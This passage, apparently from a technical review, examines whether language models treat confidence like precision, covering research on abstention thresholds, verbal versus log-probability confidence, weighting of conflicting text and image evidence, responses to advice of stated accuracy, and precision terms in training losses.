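$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T-C}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is confidence and $\tau$ is the policy temperature, which sets how gradually behavior changes around the threshold. With a threshold of 77 and a temperature of 20, a model that is 57% confident abstains 73% of the time, and one that is 97% confident abstains 27% of the time. With a temperature of 5, the figures would be 98% and 2%.

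Both the instructed threshold and the confidence from the first phase affected whether GPT-4o answered or abstained. Adding confidence to a fit based on the threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. But GPT-4o did not follow the instruction closely. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80, yet it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46.

The other models also used confidence, with different settings:

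| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, free choice | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Implicit threshold, free choice | 77% | 38% | 74% | 68% |
| Policy temperature, free choice | 20 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Policy temperature, instructed threshold | 31 | 17 | 39 | 29 |
| Weight on confidence relative to instructed threshold | 1.80 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 1.49 |

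A weight of 1 would mean that one extra point of confidence offsets one extra point of threshold.

Gemma hardly abstained under the original instruction until the threshold reached 80, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. They also left out a Llama model with 70 billion parameters because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when abstaining was optional. The results show that confidence can guide abstention in several models, but not that it does so under every prompt.

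Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instructed threshold changes the decision but not the underlying confidence. Their main evidence is that confidence from the first phase still predicted abstention at every threshold. But that confidence came from a separate, earlier run with no threshold, so the instruction could not have changed it. Confidence measured during the fourth phase did depend on the threshold. The researchers attribute this to the decision, which is plausible, but the instruction could also have changed how the model evaluated its answers.

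### Guessing in a recent model

The position of a threshold affects how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly and gave no answer on the other 49%.

GPT-6 Astra may still use its confidence despite its 51% guessing rate. It might have a low confidence threshold for answering, or be highly confident in many of its wrong answers. The same calculation for the free-choice phase gives guessing rates of 5% for DeepSeek, 19% for GPT-4o, 27% for Qwen and 53% for Gemma, and confidence predicted abstention in all four models.

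The 49% doesn't show that the model uses its confidence either, since a model that abstained at random could produce the same figure. Testing this would require measuring the model's confidence on each question and checking whether it abstained on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Showing that confidence caused the abstention would also require intervening on that confidence.

Guessing rates can also change much more than knowledge does. Between the extremes of steering, Gemma's guessing rate rose from about 17% to 86%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave fell by less than six points. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% was down from 92%, but Artificial Analysis found only a modest rise in accuracy. Either a higher threshold or confidence that had become better at identifying errors could explain most of that drop.

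### Correctness or commitment

In the abstention experiments, verbal confidence predicted abstention even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence. This was surprising because verbal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60) than log-probability confidence did (0.63 to 0.75). Kumaran (2026) tested whether verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

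The experiment had two stages, like experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to keep waiting for a reward. In the first stage, a model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or abstain.

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran compared how well it predicted the later decision with how well it predicted correctness:

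$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B's verbal confidence predicted abstention (AUROC 0.80) much better than correctness (0.53), while its log-probability confidence predicted both about equally well (0.64 and 0.66). Across four models that answered without reasoning, on two tests each, the median gap (abstention AUROC minus correctness AUROC) was +0.13 for verbal confidence given in words such as "Likely" and +0.02 for log-probability confidence. The log-probability gap was larger in some cases, including +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Across four reasoning models, on four tests each, the median gap for verbal confidence was +0.16.

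When Kumaran removed the prompt's warning that it was better to be safe than sorry, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but verbal confidence still generally predicted abstention better than correctness.

Confidence can predict what someone does better than it predicts whether they are right, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. For example, someone might open the window whenever they are at least 80% sure that the room is above 22 degrees. Their confidence then perfectly predicts whether they open the window, but it predicts less well whether the room is that warm.

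Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran removed the part of log-probability confidence that verbal confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). So verbal confidence contains information about the later decision that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

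Kumaran concludes that this information is a separate commitment signal, and argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. But noise can predict a decision that depends on it. Suppose someone uses a faulty thermometer to decide whether to open a window. They will open it more often when the thermometer reads too high, so the thermometer's error predicts their decision even though the error is unrelated to the actual temperature. The thermometer is still an instrument for measuring temperature. Verbal confidence could likewise be a poor estimate of correctness whose errors affect the model's decision.

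In several cases, the remainder was lower for correct answers than for wrong ones, which Kumaran treats as especially strong evidence. The calculation can produce this reversal when a model gives nearly every answer the same score. Subtracting the part of the score predicted from the log-probabilities then leaves a remainder that mostly ranks answers in the reverse order of their log-probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numeric scores were 100. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, about as far below chance as the AUROC of Gemma 4's log-probability confidence was above it. This problem does not explain why the remainder usually predicted abstention, since it would tend to weaken that prediction too.

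The prompts may explain some of the overlap. For both verbal confidence and the decision, the model was shown its own answer and had to evaluate it, whereas log-probability confidence came from the run in which the model chose the answer. Two evaluations of a displayed answer might agree for reasons unrelated to commitment.

### The state after the answer

In Gemma 4, Kumaran also examined the token just after the answer, where earlier work had found a stored evaluation that influenced verbal confidence. Although the model had not yet been offered the choice to abstain, a readout from this token predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Another readout predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two readouts used directions almost at right angles. At the end of the question, before the answer, the decision readout reached only 0.68, so most of this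 information appeared once the model had answered.

Kumaran then built a steering direction from the difference between trials with high and low verbal confidence. These trials came from the first stage, where the prompt had not offered the option to abstain. Kumaran removed the part this direction shared with a similar direction for log-probability confidence, then added the rest to Gemma 4's state during the second stage. Steering toward low confidence raised abstention above its usual rate of about 15%. Steering toward high confidence lowered it by less, perhaps because the rate was already low.

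This removes one weakness of the earlier steering experiment, since the model had no abstention option when it produced the states used to derive the direction. It doesn't fully separate confidence from a tendency to abstain. The state after the answer already predicted the later decision well, so trials with high and low verbal confidence would also differ in that tendency. Kumaran tested separate directions only in Gemma 4, because in Gemma 3 the directions for the two kinds of confidence were too similar to separate cleanly.

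Kumaran proposes that an internal state influences both the written score and the decision, not that the score causes the decision. This proposal fits the steering results better than an account in which confidence has no effect until someone asks for it. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that internal states related to confidence can affect whether a model gives its answer. Neither study establishes how much those states concern correctness.

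### A threshold and a gain

Using confidence to decide whether to answer is different from using precision to weight evidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident that Australia's capital is Canberra. It answers "Canberra" if the threshold is 60% and abstains if the threshold is 80%, but its belief about the capital is the same in both cases.

Now suppose the model reads a guidebook that names Sydney. As with the thermometer, the guidebook's precision determines how far the model's belief should move, and the city it names determines the direction. Under the abstention rule, however, higher confidence always makes the model more likely to answer, regardless of what any new evidence supports.

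The steering results fit a shift better than a gain. Because Gemma 3 always chose the most probable option, multiplying the distance between its confidence and its threshold would not have changed any choice. A confidence of 70% stays above a threshold of 60% even if the 10-point distance is doubled. Steering raised abstention from 7.0% to 66.5%, so it must have moved many questions across the threshold.

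Neither study gave a model new evidence that conflicted with its answer. The same internal state could also affect how readily a model changes its answer when given such evidence, but abstention experiments can't show whether it does.

### How far the rule resembles policy precision

The abstention rule is closer to policy precision, $\gamma$, which controls how consistently an agent chooses the better-rated course of action. When there are only two policies, answering and abstaining, the active inference rule becomes

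$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[G_{\text{answer}} - G_{\text{abstain}}]\big)$$

where $G$ is lower for the better policy. To connect this to confidence, suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs $1-T$, with $C$ and $T$ now written as fractions. The expected cost of answering is $1-C$, so the difference in brackets is $T-C$. The two rules are then identical if $\gamma = 1/\tau$.

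On this reading, GPT-4o's implicit threshold of 77% means that it treated abstaining as 23% as bad as a wrong answer. Its policy temperature of 0.20 corresponds to a policy precision of about 5. Confidence affects the rating of each policy, while policy precision determines how strongly differences in ratings affect the choice. A model with low policy precision would therefore often abstain even when it was very confident in its answer.

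The match is partly algebraic, because many theories of choice use the same formula. Expected free energy can also include the value of reducing uncertainty, which the simple penalties above leave out. That value could matter in the instructed-threshold phase, where the prompt described abstaining as asking another model for advice.

A larger difference is what makes the choices look gradual. In active inference, low policy precision makes the agent's choice less decisive. GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen always chose the most probable option in these experiments, so their decisions involved no deliberate randomness. Their behavior looked gradual because the researchers predicted it from confidence measured in a separate run. Two questions with the same measured confidence could lead to different decisions if the model's state differed in ways the measurement missed. A better measurement would lower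 the fitted temperature without any change in the model, so the temperature partly reflects what the researchers could not measure. DeepSeek is a partial exception because the software sampled its answers at random.

An agent in active inference also estimates its policy precision and adjusts it as events confirm or contradict its plans, while the temperatures in the table are constants fitted to all of a model's choices in a phase. GPT-4o's temperature rose from 20 to 31 between the free-choice and instructed-threshold phases, but the prompt also changed, which could explain the rise. The steering analysis doesn't isolate policy precision either, because the 26% that ran through a changed decision rule could include a change in the threshold as well as in how sharply the model switches.

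An experiment could test for policy precision more directly by giving a model feedback on a series of answers. If the model adjusts something like policy precision, unexpected failures should make its later choices depend less consistently on its confidence, even after researchers account for changes in its confidence or threshold. If failures only make it abstain more often, a higher threshold would be enough to explain the change.

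## Whether models weigh evidence by its reliability

Researchers have tested whether language models give more weight to reliable evidence by presenting them with evidence that conflicts with other evidence or with their existing knowledge, and varying how reliable it is. This is the closest equivalent in language models to replacing a precise thermometer with a noisy one.

### Combining two cues

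In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed that people who judge an object by sight and touch weight each sense by its reliability, the inverse of its variance, as in the Gaussian update. Suppose a block looks 50 millimeters wide and feels 55, with a standard deviation of 1 for sight and 2 for touch. Sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the best estimate is 51. If blur raises the standard deviation of sight to 4, the weights swap and the best estimate becomes 54, although the block still looks 50 millimeters wide.

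*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tests nine language models for similar behavior. Its benchmark, BayesBench, has four estimation tasks: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation given its transcript. In the first three tasks, the models received text, an image or both.

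When people make many such estimates in a row, their answers drift toward the middle of the range they have seen. A Bayesian observer would do the same, because it combines each noisy measurement with a prior based on earlier ones. Ma and colleagues fitted this kind of weighted average to the models' answers and recorded the weight on the prior. They then changed the task in five ways, each of which should raise this weight. Two changed the instructions, by saying that the data were noisy or by also giving the range of recent values. Two blurred the images, and one showed the model more of its earlier trials.

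For each change on each task, a model gained a point if its weight on the prior rose or stayed the same, and lost a point if that weight fell. It got zero if it almost ignored what it was shown. Out of 15 possible points, GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9, Llama 4 Maverick 10.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.7. These scores are averages over resampled data.

This consistency score counts only the direction of each shift. If blurring an image should raise the weight on the prior from 0.1 to 0.4, a model gets the same point whether it raises the weight to 0.4, raises it to 0.11, or leaves it unchanged. One of the new instructions told the models to behave like a Bayesian observer, so a point gained there may only show that the model followed instructions.

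GPT-5 Mini had the highest consistency score but combined text and images inefficiently. On the path task, its error with only the text was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. With only the image, its error was 20% of that baseline. If the two errors were unbiased and independent, inverse-variance weighting would give the image about 0.25% of the total weight. But when GPT-5 Mini had both, the image still affected its estimates, which were less accurate than a correctly weighted combination would have been.

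The text described the path in detail, and the researchers could not fully switch off GPT-5 Mini's reasoning. It may therefore have calculated the distance from the text, in which case the best strategy was to ignore the picture. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was more accurate with both inputs than the inverse-variance combination of its separate estimates. A flexible statistical model fitted Llama's combined answers better than any weighted average did, so Llama was probably doing more than choosing good weights.

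### When text and image disagree

Several studies have found that models trust text too much when it conflicts with an image, while others have found that models prefer images. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) compares these findings with early research on human perception. Psychologists first thought that one sense dominates when the senses conflict, until experiments with degraded vision showed that the dominant sense can change depending on how reliable each sense is.

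Barua and colleagues collected 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, a passage might describe a gray sky while the photograph showed a blue one. They degraded the passage by replacing between 0% and 100% of its words with random ones, and the image by blurring it. Each had six levels of degradation, so every question had 36 versions. They didn't count either answer as correct, because they wanted to predict which one the model would favor.

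Their proposed rule adds up the evidence:

$$s = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the model's log-odds for the text's answer over the image's. The text evidence is $e_T$ and the image evidence is $e_V$, which is negative when it favors the image's answer. $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are their weights, and $\pi_0$ is the model's bias between the two answers before it receives either source.

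The researchers gave each model the question alone, with only the passage, with only the image, and with both, which let them measure everything except the weights. They calculated the text evidence as the change in log-odds when the passage is added to the question, and the image evidence the same way. That left two weights to fit for each model on each of three sets of questions.

They fitted these weights on versions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences on new questions with both sources degraded. The table shows the share of variance that each rule explained ($R^2$).

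| Model | Weighted sum | Sum with both weights fixed at 1 | More confident source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The rule in the last column, under which a model always follows whichever source makes it more confident, is the most important alternative to blending. A model using this rule would also rely less on an image as it became blurrier, so this shift alone doesn't show that a model blends its sources. But the rule predicts the models' responses less well than blending does, which is evidence that they do blend them.

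The researchers also let the weight on the passage depend on how strongly the image favored an answer. This raised $R^2$ by at most 0.001, so the passage counted about equally whether or not the image was convincing. Giving the prior its own weight and adding a constant raised $R^2$ by at most 0.017. Larger versions of three of the models gave similar results.

The weights from the first test also predicted the models' preferences under different kinds of damage, almost as well as newly fitted weights did ($R^2$ was at most 0.021 lower). In this second test, the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image, and rewrote the passage to give less and less support for its answer. A passage that had named a brand of skis might now mention only "partial lettering".

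Separating weight from evidence explains why earlier studies disagreed. Qwen3.5 and GLM gave text only 56% to 68% as much weight as images. But undamaged passages provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged images, probably because a passage states the answer while a model has to interpret an image. A model can therefore follow the text on most questions even though it gives images more weight.

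### Reliability without a separate precision

Suppose both weights are 1 and the model has no prior preference. The passage contributes +3 and the image −2, so the log-odds of the passage's answer are 1 and its probability is 0.73. Blurring the image weakens its contribution to −0.5, which raises the log-odds to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. The model now relies more on the passage, although neither weight has changed.

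With weights closer to those of Qwen3.5 (0.5 for text and 0.8 for images), the probability starts at 0.48 and rises to 0.75. The weights affect which source prevails, but the rise still comes entirely from the weaker image evidence.

A model can therefore respond to reliability without estimating precision separately. Barua and colleagues make the same point about choices between distinct answers, where a less reliable source supplies weaker evidence. In the earlier warm-or-cool formula, a noisy thermometer and a reading close to 22 degrees can produce the same log-odds.

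The measured image evidence, $e_V$, is ambiguous in the same way. A model given a blurred photograph of the sky may be unable to make out the color, or it may make out the color but discount it after detecting that the photograph is poor. Either would weaken the model's preference when it has only the image, so $e_V$ would already include any discount. The fixed weights therefore don't show whether the model estimates reliability. They are not precisions either, because precision should fall as an image gets blurrier, and these weights stayed the same.

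To find a separate weight for reliability, an experimenter has to change what they tell a model about a source while keeping the source's content the same. For example, a person who reads 24 degrees on a thermometer should shift their temperature estimate less toward 24 if they learn that the thermometer is often ten degrees off. The display is just as easy to read as before, so only the person's trust in the thermometer can explain the difference.

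### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked language models which of two latitudes was right for a city, and measured their confidence from the probabilities they gave the two answers. They then showed each model an answer supposedly from a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The second model was invented, so the researchers could vary its stated accuracy while keeping its answer the same.

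In half of the conditions, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. They could do this because a language model, unlike a person, has no memory of an earlier answer unless that answer is in the input.

Bayes' rule gives a simple standard for this task. If the model has confidence $c$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the odds that the first answer is right become

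$$\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

These odds are less than 1 when $a$ is greater than $c$, so the model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. With advice that is 50%, 60% or 70% accurate, it should switch when its confidence is below that percentage.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B mostly switched answers when its confidence was below 77%, 92% or 96%, depending on the stated accuracy of the advice. Nothing else in the advice changed, so the stated accuracy clearly mattered. This is better evidence of a precision-like weight than the blurred images are, because a higher stated accuracy doesn't make the advice easier to read.

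However, advice that is right 50% of the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. Gemma still usually gave up answers after such advice, even when its confidence in them was as high as 77%. This resembles the friend's whisper in the thermometer example, which moved the estimate regardless of how reliable the thermometer was.

Log-odds separate any general lean toward opposing advice from the response to the advice's stated accuracy. The ideal thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70% correspond to log-odds of 0, 0.41 and 0.85, while Gemma's correspond to 1.21, 2.44 and 3.18. Gemma's threshold was 1.21 too high for worthless advice, with a stated accuracy of 50%. Raising the stated accuracy to 70% raised the threshold by 1.97, when it should have risen by 0.85. Gemma therefore seems to have leaned toward opposing advice of any quality and also reacted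 about 2.3 times too strongly to differences in quality. These figures are rough because they rest on only three thresholds and log-odds change quickly as confidence nears 100%.

Gemma was also less likely to change answers it was confident in, but this alone doesn't show that its confidence works as a precision. In ideal updating, the log-odds of the prior and the advice add, so the same advice should shift a confident model's log-odds as much as an uncertain one's. The confident model keeps its answer because it started further from the threshold for switching. The ideal change in probability is therefore largest at moderate confidence and small near certainty. The changes in Gemma's confidence did not follow this curve.

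Some models did not use the advice this way. DeepSeek 7B answered the latitude questions about as well as the other models but did not follow the advice it got from another model.

### Opposing and supporting advice

Precision is a property of the source, so a model should give an adviser's stated accuracy the same weight whether the adviser agrees or disagrees with it. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in the model's confidence with the change Bayes' rule would give, and a ratio of 1 between them would be ideal.

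| Model | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

All three models overreacted to opposing advice but responded almost correctly to supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. But if deference were the only cause, supporting advice should also have made the models too confident, and it did so only slightly.

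The ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because confidence cannot rise above 100%. Suppose a model is 80% confident and receives advice that is 80% accurate. Agreement should raise its confidence to 94%, and a rise to 100% would give a ratio of only 1.4. Disagreement should lower its confidence to 50%, and a fall to zero would give a ratio of 2.7. Calculating the ratios from log-odds would remove this ceiling. The ratios are also undefined for advice that is 50% accurate, because the ideal change is zero.

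Despite these problems, the thresholds, which don't depend on the ratios, clearly show the overreaction to opposing advice. It remains uncertain how much smaller the reaction to supporting advice was.

The source of the first answer also affected the models' responses. Seeing its own first answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, although the answer added no new information about the city. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85% of its answers if they were hidden and 39% if they were visible.

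In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Across all types of advice, Gemma then switched away from that answer 33% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31%). Gemma wrongly gave the answer less weight when it was attributed to another model than when it was presented as Gemma's own. Another model's answer could be new evidence, while Gemma's own only repeated what it had already worked out.

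### Authority and tone

In conversation, people rarely state how accurate a source is. They are more likely to say that a claim came from an encyclopedia, a rumor or a relative. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested how such attributions affect whether models accept false claims. They expressed a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways. For example, they attributed the claim that London is the capital of France to the World Factbook, to hearsay or to somebody's brother.

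After each claim, the model had to say whether the true answer was correct and whether the false answer was correct. It counted as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. The analysis covered 16 models from three families and used only facts the model already knew.

On average across the models, appeals to authority were more persuasive than expected by chance, while weak wording, such as "might be", and reports of somebody's belief were less persuasive. This is roughly the pattern we would see if the models took a source's reliability into account.

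However, claims phrased as if to a child, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", and emotional appeals also persuaded the models significantly more than average. None of these makes a claim more likely to be true. The models responded to credibility but also to other features of the wording, much as any opposing advice influenced Gemma.

The meaning of the sentences may also explain some of the results. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true when London isn't the capital, so a model could accept the whole sentence and still answer "Paris". "Suppose London is the capital of France" is an instruction to reason as if it were. Such suppositions were persuasive, but a model that answered "London" may have been following the instruction without accepting the claim as true.

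All the claims contradicted facts that the models knew, so the experiment couldn't test whether a credible source also has more influence when its claims are true. Authority might increase the weight a model gives to whatever the source says, or it might just make the model more willing to accept false claims. The latitude experiment is more informative on this point because it used both opposing and supporting advice.

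### When the evidence changes

So far, each model has had to weigh one or two pieces of evidence. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, a long stream of random numbers between 0 and 999 that followed a bell curve. The model had to predict the next number. After about 100 numbers, its predicted probabilities closely matched the true curve, although nobody had told it the mean or spread and its weights stayed fixed.

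In one experiment, the numbers had a standard deviation of 100 throughout, but their mean jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700. The predictions' spread also increased, and it took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

The researchers compared Llama with an ideal observer that assumes the mean and spread never change, and so averages all the numbers it has seen. After 100 numbers from the new distribution, this observer's predictions would center on 336, so Llama adapted much faster. But such an observer is a poor standard for a stream that does change. The comparison shows that Llama does not weight all past numbers equally, but not how close it comes to a Kalman filter or an observer that expects occasional jumps.

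When the mean jumped repeatedly between 300 and 700, Llama adapted faster each time. It may have learned how often the stream changes, like a filter that estimates volatility. It might instead have matched new values to the two distributions from earlier in the stream and reused its earlier predictions. A jump to a new mean, such as 500, would help distinguish the two explanations. If Llama had learned to expect change, it should adapt quickly there too.

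The wider spread after a jump, which looks like a drop in precision, can have two causes. The model's estimate of the mean might be uncertain, or its estimate of the noise in the numbers might have risen. As in the Kalman filter, uncertainty about the mean should speed up learning and a higher noise estimate should slow it down, but the spread of the predictions doesn't distinguish the two causes.

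Foucault and Meyniel solved this problem in their small networks by changing a precision signal and measuring how far the next prediction moved. The Llama study by Sarfati and colleagues comes close to making the same test possible. They found that the model's internal states formed one curved path as the mean varied and another as the spread varied. To move predictions from a mean of 300 toward one of 700, they first steered in a straight line between the corresponding states. This took the model off the curve and widened its predictions. Steering along the curve changed the mean while keeping the spread much closer to its original value.

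An experimenter who wants to change only a model's precision must avoid side effects like this. A natural next step would be to steer along the path for spread, then give the model a new number and measure how much its prediction changes. Sarfati and colleagues did not measure this, so their results show that the model represents the spread of its predictions, but not that this representation controls how fast the model learns.

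### A prior of known strength

Evidence can also conflict with what a model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models handle this conflict by giving them documents with the correct answer altered. The models often adopted the false answer even when they had answered correctly without the document. They did so less often when they had been more confident in their original answer, as measured by token probabilities, or when the altered answer was less plausible.

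Both effects are in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but nobody knew how strong the models' priors should have been, so there was no correct rate at which to accept the documents. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on text records of puzzle games. The researchers wrote the games themselves, so they controlled exactly what the models could learn.

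In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key could therefore mean bad luck or a changed lock. If a fraction $\nu$ of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures, is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}$$

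Each failure is five times as likely if the lock has changed than if it hasn't, so it multiplies the odds of a change by five and adds 1.61 to the log-odds, whatever the prior. If 5% of locks change, the probability of a changed lock rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If 30% change, one failure raises it to 68%.

The models matched this closely. For a lock that changed 5% of the time, they put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. They also switched sooner for locks that changed more often, so they combined the strength of the prior with the amount of evidence. However, each failure shifted their probabilities less when a type of obstacle was rare in the training games, although one might have expected a less familiar rule to be easier to overturn.

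The models matched the formula partly by imitation. Their training games came from a scripted player that switched tools with exactly the probability the formula gives. When the researchers replaced most of these games with ones by a player who switched too late, the models switched about as rarely as that player did. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to weigh evidence correctly from good examples, but not that it would do so after learning from people who weigh evidence badly.

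The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that earn a reward in the game. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability that the lock has changed passes about 44%. Training lowered the probability the models gave to the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. The models earned more reward, but the probability they gave to the hammer no longer matched the probability that the lock had changed.

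The figures after one failure and after two moved in opposite directions, away from the 44% threshold. In log-odds, the first figure's distance from the threshold roughly doubled and the second's roughly tripled. A second failure therefore shifted the models' choices much more than before, but this was not a change in how they weigh evidence. Giving each failure more weight would have raised both figures, and strengthening the prior would have lowered both.

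This resembles an increase in policy precision. But the experiment measured only the models' choices, so their estimates of whether the lock had changed might have shifted as well.

The study used only simple puzzles and tiny models, with at most 85 million parameters. But the result affects how to interpret experiments on larger models, most of which have also been trained with reinforcement learning. If a model's probabilities have become more extreme, they will change more sharply in response to new evidence, even if the evidence has the same weight in its beliefs. This could partly explain why Gemma switched so abruptly to its adviser's answer. It would not explain why worthless advice could overturn an answer in which Gemma had 70% confidence, because more extreme probabilities should make a model more likely to keep such an answer.

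## Whether confidence changes what a model learns in training

Reading a guidebook can change a language model's answer for the rest of a conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Training does change them, so it affects the model's answers in every later conversation. Confidence would work as precision in training if it changed how far each example moves the weights.

### Ordinary next-token training

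Language models first learn by predicting text. For each token, the training software calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, starting from the logits. If $y$ is the token that came next, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its slope with respect to the logit of any token $i$ is

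$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

where the target $t_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The slope is the predicted probability minus the target, which is a prediction error with its sign reversed. Training pushes each logit in the opposite direction to its slope.

Suppose the training text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and compare three models that are about to predict the last word.

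| | Confident and wrong | Torn between two cities | Unsure among 20 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability of Sydney | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Slope for Canberra | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| Slope for Sydney | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The confident model gets almost twice as large a correction as the torn one. In the Gaussian update, a given error gets less weight when the old estimate is more certain. In language model training, the model's confidence is already part of the error, and there is no separate measure of how reliable the model's belief or the text is. If the model gives two tokens the same probabilities, a mistaken word in a forum post produces as large a correction as a word in an encyclopedia.

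As the slopes then pass back through the network, its connection strengths and unit activity multiply them. The same error at the logits can therefore change the weights by different amounts, but nothing in ordinary training sets these factors to match reliability.

### A loss that contains precision

Other kinds of network have an explicit precision term. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, built on earlier work on noise that varies with the input. One of their tasks was to estimate how far away the object at each pixel of an image is. For each pixel, the network produces an estimate $\hat{y}$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is

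$$L = \frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

With $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$, this is the free-energy formula for estimating precision. The slope with respect to the estimate is the error divided by the variance. An error of 2 gives a slope of size 2 when the variance is 1, but only 0.5 when the variance is 4, so the variance the network outputs affects how much it learns from each pixel.

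The network learns the variances from its errors, without being given the correct values. The log term stops it from predicting high variance for every pixel. Kendall and Gal call the reduced influence of noisy data "learned attenuation" and report that it improved performance by 1–3%.

The variance in this loss represents noise in the observations, which more data would not remove. Kendall and Gal found that this variance alone could not identify inputs unlike any in the training data, so they separately estimated uncertainty about the network's weights, which more data would reduce.

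In a known training failure, a network treats a difficult scene it could have learned as noise. Early on, it predicts the scene poorly, and raising the variance is a quick way to lower the loss. For a single example, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. At that variance, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction has a size of one divided by the error, so an error of 2 gives 0.5 and an error of 10 gives only 0.1. The network therefore learns least from the examples it fits worst. Its prediction for the difficult scene stays poor, which makes the high variance seem justified.

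One remedy is to hold the variance fixed until the estimates are reasonably good. Another is to multiply each example's loss by a power of its variance, treating this factor as a constant so the network can't lower its loss by changing it. Multiplying by $\sigma$ makes the slope the error divided by $\sigma$, which has a size of 1 for both of the errors above. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ restores the ordinary slope but also removes the protection against noisy data.

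Kendall and Gal adapted the idea to classification by adding noise to the logits, whose variance the network predicts. A language model could in principle learn in a similar way, but the ordinary next-token loss has no such variance.

### Uncertainty about each weight

Precision could also enter training through the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes in the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses one learning rate for every weight. Adam, a widely used alternative, gives each weight its own step size:

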